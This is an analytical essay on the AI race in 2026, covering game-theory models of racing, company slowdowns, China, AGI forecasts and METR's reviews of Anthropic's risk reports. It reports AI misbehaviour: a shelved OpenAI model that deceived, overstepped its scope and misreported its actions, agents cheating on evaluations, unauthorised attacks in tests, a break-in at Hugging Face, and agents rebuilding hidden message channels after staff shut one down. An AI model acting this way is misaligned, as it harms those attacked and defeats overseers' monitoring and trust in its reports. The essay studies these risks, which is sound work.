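In an example with invented numbers, two companies compete for a prize worth 100, such as the profits from a new kind of AI, and a catastrophe would wipe out the prize. If both are careful, they split it evenly and the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent, so each expects 0.98 × 50, or 49, on average. If only one goes fast, it gets 80 and the other gets 20, but the risk rises to 10 per cent. The fast company then expects 72 and the careful one 18. If both go fast, they split the prize evenly at a risk of 20 per cent, and each expects 40.

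| What one company expects | Its rival is careful | Its rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| If it is careful | 49 | 18 |
| If it goes fast | 72 | 40 |

Each company does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. It gets 72 instead of 49 if the rival is careful, and 40 instead of 18 if the rival goes fast. So both go fast and get 40 each, when they could have had 49 each by being careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even when both companies are sensible and understand the risk. A promise to be careful wouldn't help much, since each company would gain by breaking it.

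A penalty for going fast can reverse this result. A company gains 23 by going fast if its rival is careful and 22 if its rival is fast, so a penalty above 23 makes being careful the better choice in both cases. Both companies would then be careful, never pay the penalty and earn 49 instead of 40. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a rule requiring care even though it wouldn't be careful on its own.

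Fear of a catastrophe could have the same effect. Suppose each company would lose an amount *L* in a catastrophe, on top of the prize. Going fast against a careful rival raises the risk from 2 to 10 per cent, so care is better once 0.08*L* exceeds 23. That requires an *L* above about 288, nearly three times the entire prize. Against a fast rival, 220 is enough. Executives could lose much more than money, including their lives, but they may also think their own company adds little to the danger. If going fast raised the risk from 2 to only 3 per cent, *L* would have to exceed 2,860 to deter a company with a careful rival.

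### What do published models of the race find?

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) analysed a longer race in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. In each round, a team either follows safety precautions, which takes effort, or skips them and moves *s* times as fast. The race ends after an unpredictable number of rounds, and the first team to finish wins a large prize. A team that always skips the precautions has a probability *p* of a disaster in which it loses everything it has gained. Over time, teams tend to copy whichever strategy has been more successful.

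If the prize is large enough, the teams do better collectively by being safe when the risk of disaster, *p*, is above 1 − 1/*s*, where *s* is how many times faster a team moves if it skips precautions. But they settle on safety on their own only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If skipping precautions doubles a team's speed, these thresholds are 50 and 83 per cent. At a disaster risk of 70 per cent, the teams would still race, although all of them would be better off being careful.

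In the model, speed is also better for the group when the risk is below 50 per cent. This isn't very reassuring, because the model includes only the reckless team's losses, and most victims of the disasters Bengio fears would be outsiders. If it included their losses, safety would be better for society at much lower levels of risk, but the teams would have no more reason to choose it.

People often cooperate in repeated games by doing whatever the other player did last time. Han and colleagues found that this doesn't help in the race they modelled, perhaps because a team that waits to see its rival speed up is already behind. Penalties work better. If safe teams can bring a reckless team to a halt, even if they must halt too, safe behaviour can prevail throughout the range where racing leaves everyone worse off. But penalties can also hold back useful innovation when the risk is low. Rewards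 for safe teams, such as shared knowledge or staff, avoid that problem in some scenarios.

The model contains no data on real AI companies, so it can't show that they face such a dilemma. Han and colleagues also warn that believing in a race can do harm whether or not the race is real, since people who fear missing out may cut corners. Bengio gives an example of this belief in his October letter to AI researchers. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic and told TIME of an "atmosphere of almost resignation" there. Coxon said people had accepted that the race was happening and just tried to make their own work as safe as possible. This is one former employee's account, but it supports Bengio's view that the race depends partly on what people believe about it.

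### Signs of racing in 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and the GPT-6 Sol and Luna models later that month, and it planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, called this pace "breakneck speed". OpenAI said Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

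The weeks before Astra's launch are more revealing than the quick series of releases, which could simply mean that research is going well. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). "Critical" is a danger level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

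By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model on 3 September. It had strengthened the safeguards and at first gave access only to businesses, so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems. Still, less than four weeks passed between the first warning and the release, and the evidence of danger grew stronger in that time.

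OpenAI was also speeding up its own research. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (2026) reports figures the company published on 6 September. Before June, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day of human work. The typical researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest users more than $7,000. People still did nearly all the high-level planning, though, and over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

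This makes a lead more valuable. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar (2026) describes how more capable models lead to better products, which bring in more users and help OpenAI learn how to improve its systems. If AI also does more of the research, a company that is slightly ahead could extend its lead. In the illustration above, the fast company would then get an even larger share of the prize and have a stronger reason to hurry.

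Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He adds that he doesn't necessarily think greatly accelerating AI research is the right thing for researchers to do collectively, which makes the situation almost exactly a prisoner's dilemma.

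### What happened when OpenAI slowed down?

OpenAI had already slowed some of its work, pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. According to Forkast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told TIME in August that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum".

The August restrictions on Astra show how hard it is to slow a whole company by restricting one model. The Next Web reports that computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the following week, but OpenAI gave its other models 17.2 per cent more, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. Moving work to less dangerous models may still reduce the risk.

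Pachocki argued for a wider slowdown in the same September essay. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He signed the essay himself, and OpenAI didn't issue it as company policy. He wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own "as needed", but gave no test for deciding when that would be.

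One of his reasons is that reading models' chains of thought is becoming a less reliable way to monitor them. Developers try not to train this reasoning directly, so that models have no incentive to hide bad intentions. But agents now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing their reasoning out. If OpenAI trains more capable models at full speed, it may therefore lose some of its ability to notice when they misbehave.

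Three weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, also said the model was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do. Kanchwala explains in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that it did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported what it had done. OpenAI's agents had shown both faults during the summer.

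The decision probably hurt OpenAI somewhat. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it came just before the company's annual developer event and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. He gives OpenAI credit but argues that no private company should be the one to decide whether such a model is safe.

This is good evidence that a company can stop a release, but weaker evidence that it would sacrifice its competitive position for safety. An agent that oversteps its instructions and conceals its actions is also a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back. The company planned to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, so development would continue. Cancelling a release also doesn't remove the danger from a model that staff still run internally, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

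OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, which Pachocki described as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But on the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra. Jackson reports that it carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The tests were simulations, and the model often seemed to detect this, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

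### Could rivals agree to slow down together?

Anthropic's public position changed during the same period. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its own commitment to scaling safely hadn't changed and that its safeguards prevented misaligned behaviour. About a month later, in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (13 September), chief executive Dario Amodei called the exponential pace of AI development a "warning sign" and said of the industry, "We need to slow down."

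He didn't present this as an emergency stop. The News International's *Why is Anthropic's own CEO calling for a pause?* (2026) quotes him as saying in the interview, "It doesn't mean we need to panic today," and reports that he wanted outside evaluators to examine models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he had already written in January that AI was "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would find it very difficult to impose any restraints on it.

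Within about a week, Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both said publicly that the industry should slow down. That removes one possible obstacle, since neither company can assume that its main rival sees no problem. But the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, and agreeing that everyone should slow down is the easy part. They also need to know what counts as going too fast and be able to tell when a company is doing it.

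Pachocki proposed a way to measure this on 22 November, two days before CBS published its interview with Bengio. He suggested common limits based on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and other measurements. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), developers would promise not to go past a limit until they understood their models better and had better tools to monitor them. They would also agree on common tests and check one another's safety claims.

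As a first step, OpenAI published perplexity scores for its own models, which fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest. Perplexity normally can't be less than 1, so these scores must be on an adjusted scale. Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, but Pachocki didn't propose a first limit or a date for it to take effect.

A shared score would make it easier to notice that a rival was speeding up, provided the companies reported it honestly. It would also let them promise something more definite than "being careful". But perplexity mostly reflects pretraining. A company could stay within a perplexity limit and still make its agents more capable through reinforcement learning, which may be one reason Pachocki wants other measurements as well. And unless companies face consequences for breaking the promise, each still has the same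 incentive to go fast as in the illustration.

### Why not stop alone?

The companies have a serious argument against stopping alone. A company that did so would lose customers, investors and probably many of its researchers to its rivals. The dangerous AI would still arrive, perhaps only a little later, built by the people who had worried least about safety. The careful company would have less influence over how others built AI, and would no longer have the most capable models to study. Pachocki writes that OpenAI originally sought so much computing power because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier and influence the effects of advanced AI.

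Even Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute and campaigns for a slowdown, said in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that keeping people in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause". Jackson thinks companies that are behind, such as Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, have strong incentives to ignore safety concerns and release their latest models.

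A company that stops alone may still reduce the danger. In the illustration, a company that is careful while its rival goes fast cuts the risk from 20 to 10 per cent, but it expects 18 instead of 40, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Nobody knows how much a real company could reduce the danger, because that depends on whether its rivals would slow down with less competition or remain just as dangerous.

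According to Bengio, each American company also believes it must win because only it would use the technology morally. At most one of them can be right, but the belief gives each a reason to outrun the others, so their concern about safety speeds up the race.

Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is defence. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks there is a narrow window in which to use the best available models to secure critical systems. Later, people may need powerful, aligned AI to stop rogue agents as they act. This is a good reason to give defenders capable models soon, but a weaker reason to train the next model at full speed, because that model could also misbehave or help attackers. Pachocki warns that the need for defence mustn't become an excuse for recklessness.

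Bengio writes that the companies' chief executives face real constraints from shareholders, the profit motive and the race they believe they are in. But he notes that Altman and Amodei gave speeches very similar to his to the Security Council, and that Altman said "We have a choice in front of us." In Bengio's view, their companies' actions don't match these words. He told the Council that the companies could slow down, but that "we shouldn't count on it".

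His letter therefore appeals to the researchers, who can make their own choices, and asks those who truly put safety first to leave the frontier companies. If a company lost the people it needed most because it was going fast, that loss would act like the penalty in the illustration. But the appeal could backfire. The researchers most likely to respond are the ones who care most about safety, and if they left every company at once, the people who remained might be less careful. Bengio acknowledges real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders don't have.

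### What about China?

American companies could agree on limits, or the US government could impose them, but those limits wouldn't bind developers in China. If the United States slowed down and China didn't, China might gain a lasting economic and military advantage. An authoritarian government would then control the most capable AI, which is close to one of the outcomes Bengio fears most.

In an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, Amodei said it was "absolutely correct" that China would "just jump ahead and beat us" if America slowed down. He expected both countries to keep going unless there was very strong evidence of danger. But he doesn't think competition with China rules out all regulation. In a statement on American AI leadership, he defended SB 53, a California bill that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols, and disputed that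 such state rules were the real threat to the American lead.

Bengio rejects the China argument, saying that neither country nor any of the companies is prepared to build AI safely. A system that nobody can control won't reliably serve the country that built it, so building it first isn't much of a victory. He told the Security Council that "the race threatens every nation".

Suppose, in the illustration, that governments believed him and put the risk of catastrophe at 40 per cent when one side went fast and 60 per cent when both did. Going fast against a careful rival would then bring 48 (80 × 0.6), slightly less than the 49 from being careful. Against a fast rival, going fast would still be better, with 20 instead of 12. Each side would want to be careful as long as it was confident that the other would be too. Gaining that confidence would still be hard, but a promise that both sides could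 check might be enough, without any penalty. A government that put the risks at 10 and 20 per cent would keep racing.

Bengio's answer works less well if somebody does learn to control a very powerful system. It would then matter a great deal if a dictatorship won the race, for the same reasons he warns about concentration of power. He can't easily defend a long slowdown by democracies alone, but in his speech he instead asked for a rule that no company or country should develop AI that could cause large-scale harm.

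The argument also depends on how long a slowdown would last. Bengio estimates that the leading American and Chinese systems are only six to twelve months apart. A two-week pause like OpenAI's in July would use up little of a six-month lead, while a two-year pause would outlast even a twelve-month lead. The United States also has far more computing power, so it could probably recover from a short delay. The risk of falling behind China is therefore a much better argument against a long pause by America alone than against the brief delays companies have tried so far.

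Bengio's letter compares the situation with the early nuclear arms race. In 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch offered to place atomic weapons under international control. The plan collapsed within a year, and Bengio blames a race that neither side would leave first. He means this as a warning, but the comparison also suggests that understanding the danger isn't enough to make rivals stop. The United States and the Soviet Union did eventually accept some limits, including a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, but by then the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war.

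## How near are the dangers?

Bengio told the Security Council that the dangers are "real and imminent" but gave no date, and he added that the future "remains uncertain and debated". A year earlier he had put major risks five to ten years away.

AI could be improving very fast and still be too weak to cause a catastrophe, so the speed of progress and the danger of current models need separate evidence. How near the dangers are also depends on how soon AI could do most of the research behind new models, because automating that research could shorten the time between a harmless model and a dangerous one.

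### How quickly is AI improving?

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks progress by the length of the software and research tasks that agents can complete. METR times skilled people on each task, then gives the same tasks to a model, which tends to fail more often on longer ones. If a task takes a person *t* hours, the model's chance of completing it is roughly 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ). Here *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 80 per cent of four-hour tasks.

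When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the best model had a horizon of about an hour. At that rate, models would have reached 16 hours in mid-2027, but they came close about a year early. METR (2026) wrote in January that the latest models failed relatively few of its tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, so METR can't measure much beyond that length without writing new tasks.

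Cheating has made the measure less reliable too. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and the model cheated on some of the tasks. According to Metavert, its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. Other tests suggest that agents can manage some much longer tasks. METR (2026) said in its June progress report that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, including some that would take people weeks.

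Agents can now complete longer tasks, so their tendency to lose track of long tasks is less reassuring than it was. But a 50 per cent success rate is still too low for a long plan that people are trying to stop. An agent that had to complete ten tasks in a row, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, would have about a one in 1,000 chance of completing them all. If a thousand agents tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 62 per cent, although hundreds of failed attempts would probably alert somebody first.

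Progress in mathematics has been even more striking. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, original problems that researchers wrote to test AI. Benjamin Todd, a writer who was more bullish about AI than most, predicted that models would score 32 per cent on it by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September, as Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in a language that lets a computer check every step. The community that maintains the language certified it the next day.

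These results make it hard to argue that current methods can't produce deep, original reasoning. They provide less evidence of what AI would do if people left it alone. Alpöge guided the approach until near the end, and a computer could check the proof, so nobody had to trust Claude. There is no comparable way to check that an agent's plan for running a company's computers is safe.

In both mathematics and hacking, however, a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded, so developers can score millions of attempts automatically and use the scores for reinforcement learning. Growing a dangerous virus takes laboratory work, and a person usually has to inspect the result. Fast progress in mathematics is therefore a better reason to expect fast progress in cyberattacks than in biological weapons.

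### How could AI speed up its own development?

Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that the Security Council briefing took place amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves, a process called recursive self-improvement. Companies already use AI to write code for experiments, run them and analyse the results, and the process would start with this work. The AI helps researchers find better training methods sooner, and they use those methods to build a more capable model. That model can do more of the research, so the next one arrives even sooner. Eventually the AI might also choose the experiments, and people would only approve the results or watch.

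Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to develop. Each new model doubles the speed of research, but the next improvement takes 1.5 times as much work because researchers have already used the easier ideas. The next generation then takes 9 months (12 × 1.5 ÷ 2), and the one after that takes just under 7. If this continued, any number of generations would fit into four years. If the work doubled each time, every generation would take 12 months, even with AI doing more and more of it. If the work tripled, each generation would take longer than the last. These figures are invented, and nobody knows which case is closest to reality.

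Bengio's objection is mostly about trust. In April he told Wiblin that using an untrusted AI to design the next generation was "the most crazy, dangerous bet" and that companies were on track to make it. A model that recognises tests may only be pretending to be honest. If it also helped train its successor, it could pass on its own faults or do the safety work slightly badly, and the people checking it would have less time to notice. Wiblin expected companies to end up saying they had asked the AI to monitor itself and it had found nothing wrong.

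### How much research does AI already do?

The most detailed public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

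The estimate is partly based on a score that combines results from many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later growth. Anthropic may also tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

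METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October. If the pace had doubled, this would mean that without the extra help from AI, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as the explanation. But one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

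Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains in their own work, saying in informal Slack polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and even if the figure is right, the company as a whole could be only twice as fast. If AI speeds up 55 per cent of the work twelvefold and leaves the other 45 per cent unchanged, the whole job takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half as long as before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the job would still take 45 per cent of the original time. To make research nearly eight times as fast, AI would have to speed up 95 per cent of the work twelvefold.

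The remaining work includes deciding which experiments are worth running and waiting for them to finish. Brinsa points out that an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still require waiting for a training run. If a training run takes three months, adding AI researchers can't produce a new generation every month unless they find a faster way to train. Computing power is also limited, and the agents need it to run, as do the experiments they design. AI could ease these limits by finding more efficient methods or choosing better experiments, but each improvement would have to work on real hardware before it could help with the next one.

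It is also unclear how independently AI works. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms of Anthropic by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which includes the claim that Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks. Amodei answered that this was ordinary business. The percentage can show how close Anthropic is to full automation only if the remaining tasks are about as hard as those Claude leads. METR's staff mostly saw AI helping people, with early signs of more independent work in some parts of training. That fits OpenAI's account of its own research in September, when people still did most of the planning.

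AI probably speeds up the research that produces better AI, so recursive self-improvement has begun in a weak sense. Nobody has shown that the loop can run without people or that each round will be faster than the last. METR's comparison can't settle whether progress will keep accelerating, because a pace that doubled once and then stayed the same would look much like the start of a continuing acceleration. Based on newer unreleased models, METR considered a lasting change more likely than a single jump.

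Outsiders would have trouble checking whether the pace was still rising. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Anthropic was also more cautious in public than in private. According to Brinsa, it told the public in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2", but in the private version of the same report it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that Amodei asked the industry to slow down while METR was still carrying out its assessment.

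### When do forecasters expect human-level AI?

The most optimistic forecasts from the heads of AI research now put artificial general intelligence (AGI) only a few years away. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, expects it within two to three years, in 2028 or 2029 (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*, 2026). His co-founder Shane Legg gives a provisional 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026).

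A panel polled by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May gave dates about two decades later. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' median forecast for the panel's milestone was 2050. The median forecast among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, was 2047.

Much of the gap comes from different definitions of AGI. Legg has used "Minimal AGI" for a system that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can. Hassabis uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Most people couldn't pass that test, so a system could meet Legg's standard and still fall far short of Hassabis's.

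The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had to predict when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The date therefore depends on the last occupation in which AI passes that level. AI could be better than nearly all programmers, mathematicians and AI researchers without reaching the milestone, if it still did worse than 90th-percentile psychotherapists or judges.

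The panel's medians are also conditional on the milestone arriving this century. If a hypothetical forecaster sees a 20 per cent chance that it won't, a median of 2050 means a 40 per cent chance by that year, half of the remaining 80. Legg's 65 per cent has no such condition, so it would not be directly comparable with the medians even if the milestones were the same.

Forecasters' recent records are a reason to favour earlier dates. Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public missed by the most, AI experts underestimated progress by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined 90 billion dollars in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies reached 100 billion by July.

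This is a good reason to give the panel's dates less weight, and a small reason to discount those of Hassabis and Legg. But it doesn't show who will be right about AGI, because forecasters can be wrong about revenue or test scores over 18 months and still be right that the last few occupations will take decades. Todd had also expected faster progress than most, so he was judging a dispute in which his own side had done relatively well. The panel gave its answers before several of the year's biggest results, so some members might now choose earlier dates.

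In 2023 Bengio estimated that human-level AI would arrive between 2028 and 2043, which falls between the two camps. We can't infer from any of these dates when AI will become dangerous. An AI that could break into computers, copy itself and hide what it was doing might cause a disaster long before it could do every office job. A system that met Hassabis's definition might be safe if its developers had learned to control it. For Bengio's argument, the date when AI can do most AI research probably matters more than the date when it can do everything. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

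### How dangerous are the models that companies have now?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers its models up to 15 July, including one that it was using only inside the company. In it, Anthropic argues that misalignment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It thinks that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. It also expects monitoring and other safeguards to stop much of the harm if a model does misbehave.

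*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, points out that Anthropic still raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic acknowledges, among other weaknesses, that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as it makes them larger. The document even includes a review by Claude of the risk assessment. This is uncomfortably close to what Wiblin predicted, although Anthropic had outside reviewers too.

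METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers' best guess was that, as Anthropic had said, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low in July. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less weight to the safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave well.

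METR also criticized how Anthropic had reached its conclusion. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. Methods that might miss a higher risk give little reason to think that the risk is low, even if other evidence suggests that it is. Some examples that Anthropic included only in the private version made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

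In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists several of the lapses that Anthropic disclosed. In one, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. In another, training exposed models' chains of thought to grading, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader. Both lapses make it harder to be sure that Anthropic would have noticed a model plotting something, though neither shows that one was.

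METR's review has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that METR later got for its study of research speed. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after the company's feedback. The verdict applies only to Anthropic's models on one date. It doesn't cover OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face a few days earlier, or the risk that people will misuse AI.

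METR reached a similar verdict on the danger of AI taking over research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its low estimate of this risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic was less sure of its rating than before, because its best task-based tests had become so easy that they could no longer distinguish one strong model from another.

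These reviews are evidence against reading "imminent" to mean that today's models could cause a catastrophe at any moment. METR has seen more of Anthropic's private evidence than almost any other outsider and has every reason to warn of any danger it finds, yet it twice judged the risk low. Its evaluators also know about the break-ins and false transcripts Bengio cites, since they investigated the Hugging Face attack themselves. They evidently think an agent can behave that badly and still be far from able to defeat every attempt to stop it.

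The reason they gave supports Bengio's warning, however. If models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough, they become less safe as they improve, unless alignment or safeguards improve as well. At twice the old pace, the five months from mid-July to mid-December would bring roughly ten months of progress at the earlier rate. Anthropic has also released newer models since METR's review period. Low risk in July is therefore weak evidence of low risk a year later.

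Serious attacks by AI agents can fairly be called "imminent", since one has already happened, but the evidence doesn't support using the word for a loss of control that people can't reverse. Nobody has measured how much more capable a model would have to be before METR's main reason for reassurance stopped applying. It could take several generations of models or only one, and the newest models are too capable for the tests that might have given some warning.

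## Who disagrees with him, and why?

Nobody can measure how close today's models are to being dangerous, so experts who look at the same evidence reach very different conclusions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, collects well-known people's estimates of the chance that AI ends in disaster. They include:

| Person | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | under 0.01% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% |
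| Yoshua Bengio | 20% |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% |
| Paul Christiano | 46% |
| Dan Hendrycks | over 80% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 95% |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because some people meant extinction and others meant a permanent loss of human power. In 2023 Christiano, an AI safety researcher, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, but the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46 per cent.

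In 2023, Bengio estimated a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal. He has since called himself agnostic. Some of his critics think the danger is negligible, while others think disaster is almost certain.

### Is today's AI too limited to be dangerous?

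Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, now chairs AMI Labs. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that an AI takeover was science fiction and that current AI wasn't smart enough to control humanity. According to Park (2026), in the Korean article *Yann LeCun: "AI ruling humanity is science fiction"*, he said that outside mathematics and software, AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge. He also said that it doesn't understand the physical world well enough, and that fixing this will take a new kind of system that can predict what to do next as a person does. He expects progress to be gradual and spread over many fields, so he doesn't think an all-powerful AI can suddenly appear.

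If LeCun is right, that is very reassuring. A system trying to overpower people would face situations that no text describes and opponents who kept changing their plans. Even if it found a way around a safeguard, it would not be competent enough to succeed.

But mathematics and software are large exceptions. Breaking into computers is a software task, and an agent that does it needs to know very little about the physical world and may not need much intelligence. In *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, Azhar (2026) describes the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a graduate student released in November 1988. Within a day it infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. The worm couldn't adapt, and the internet recovered. A program that found a way around each countermeasure would be much harder to remove. OpenAI's agents did a little of this. After staff rebuilt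 the service the agents had been using to exchange messages, the agents found a new way to exchange them.

LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the summer's incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". He is right about the sandboxes but wrong about the instructions, which allowed the agents to use only the specified flaw. It would be more accurate to say that they were still pursuing the goal they had been given.

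LeCun and Bengio disagree less about current models than they seem to. METR's reviewers, who take the danger seriously, also thought that Anthropic's models in July weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. LeCun and Bengio mainly disagree about how long that will remain true. The year's results in mathematics and hacking are evidence against LeCun's view, but they don't show that AI can plan well in the physical world. LeCun also has a commercial interest in the limits of language models, since AMI Labs is working on an alternative.

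In Seoul, LeCun added that developing AI is safer than building jets, given suitable safety standards. Engineers can find out how much load a wing will bear by testing it until it breaks, but developers have no comparable test for a frontier model. LeCun's reassurance therefore depends on safety standards much like those Bengio is asking for.

### Is extinction science fiction?
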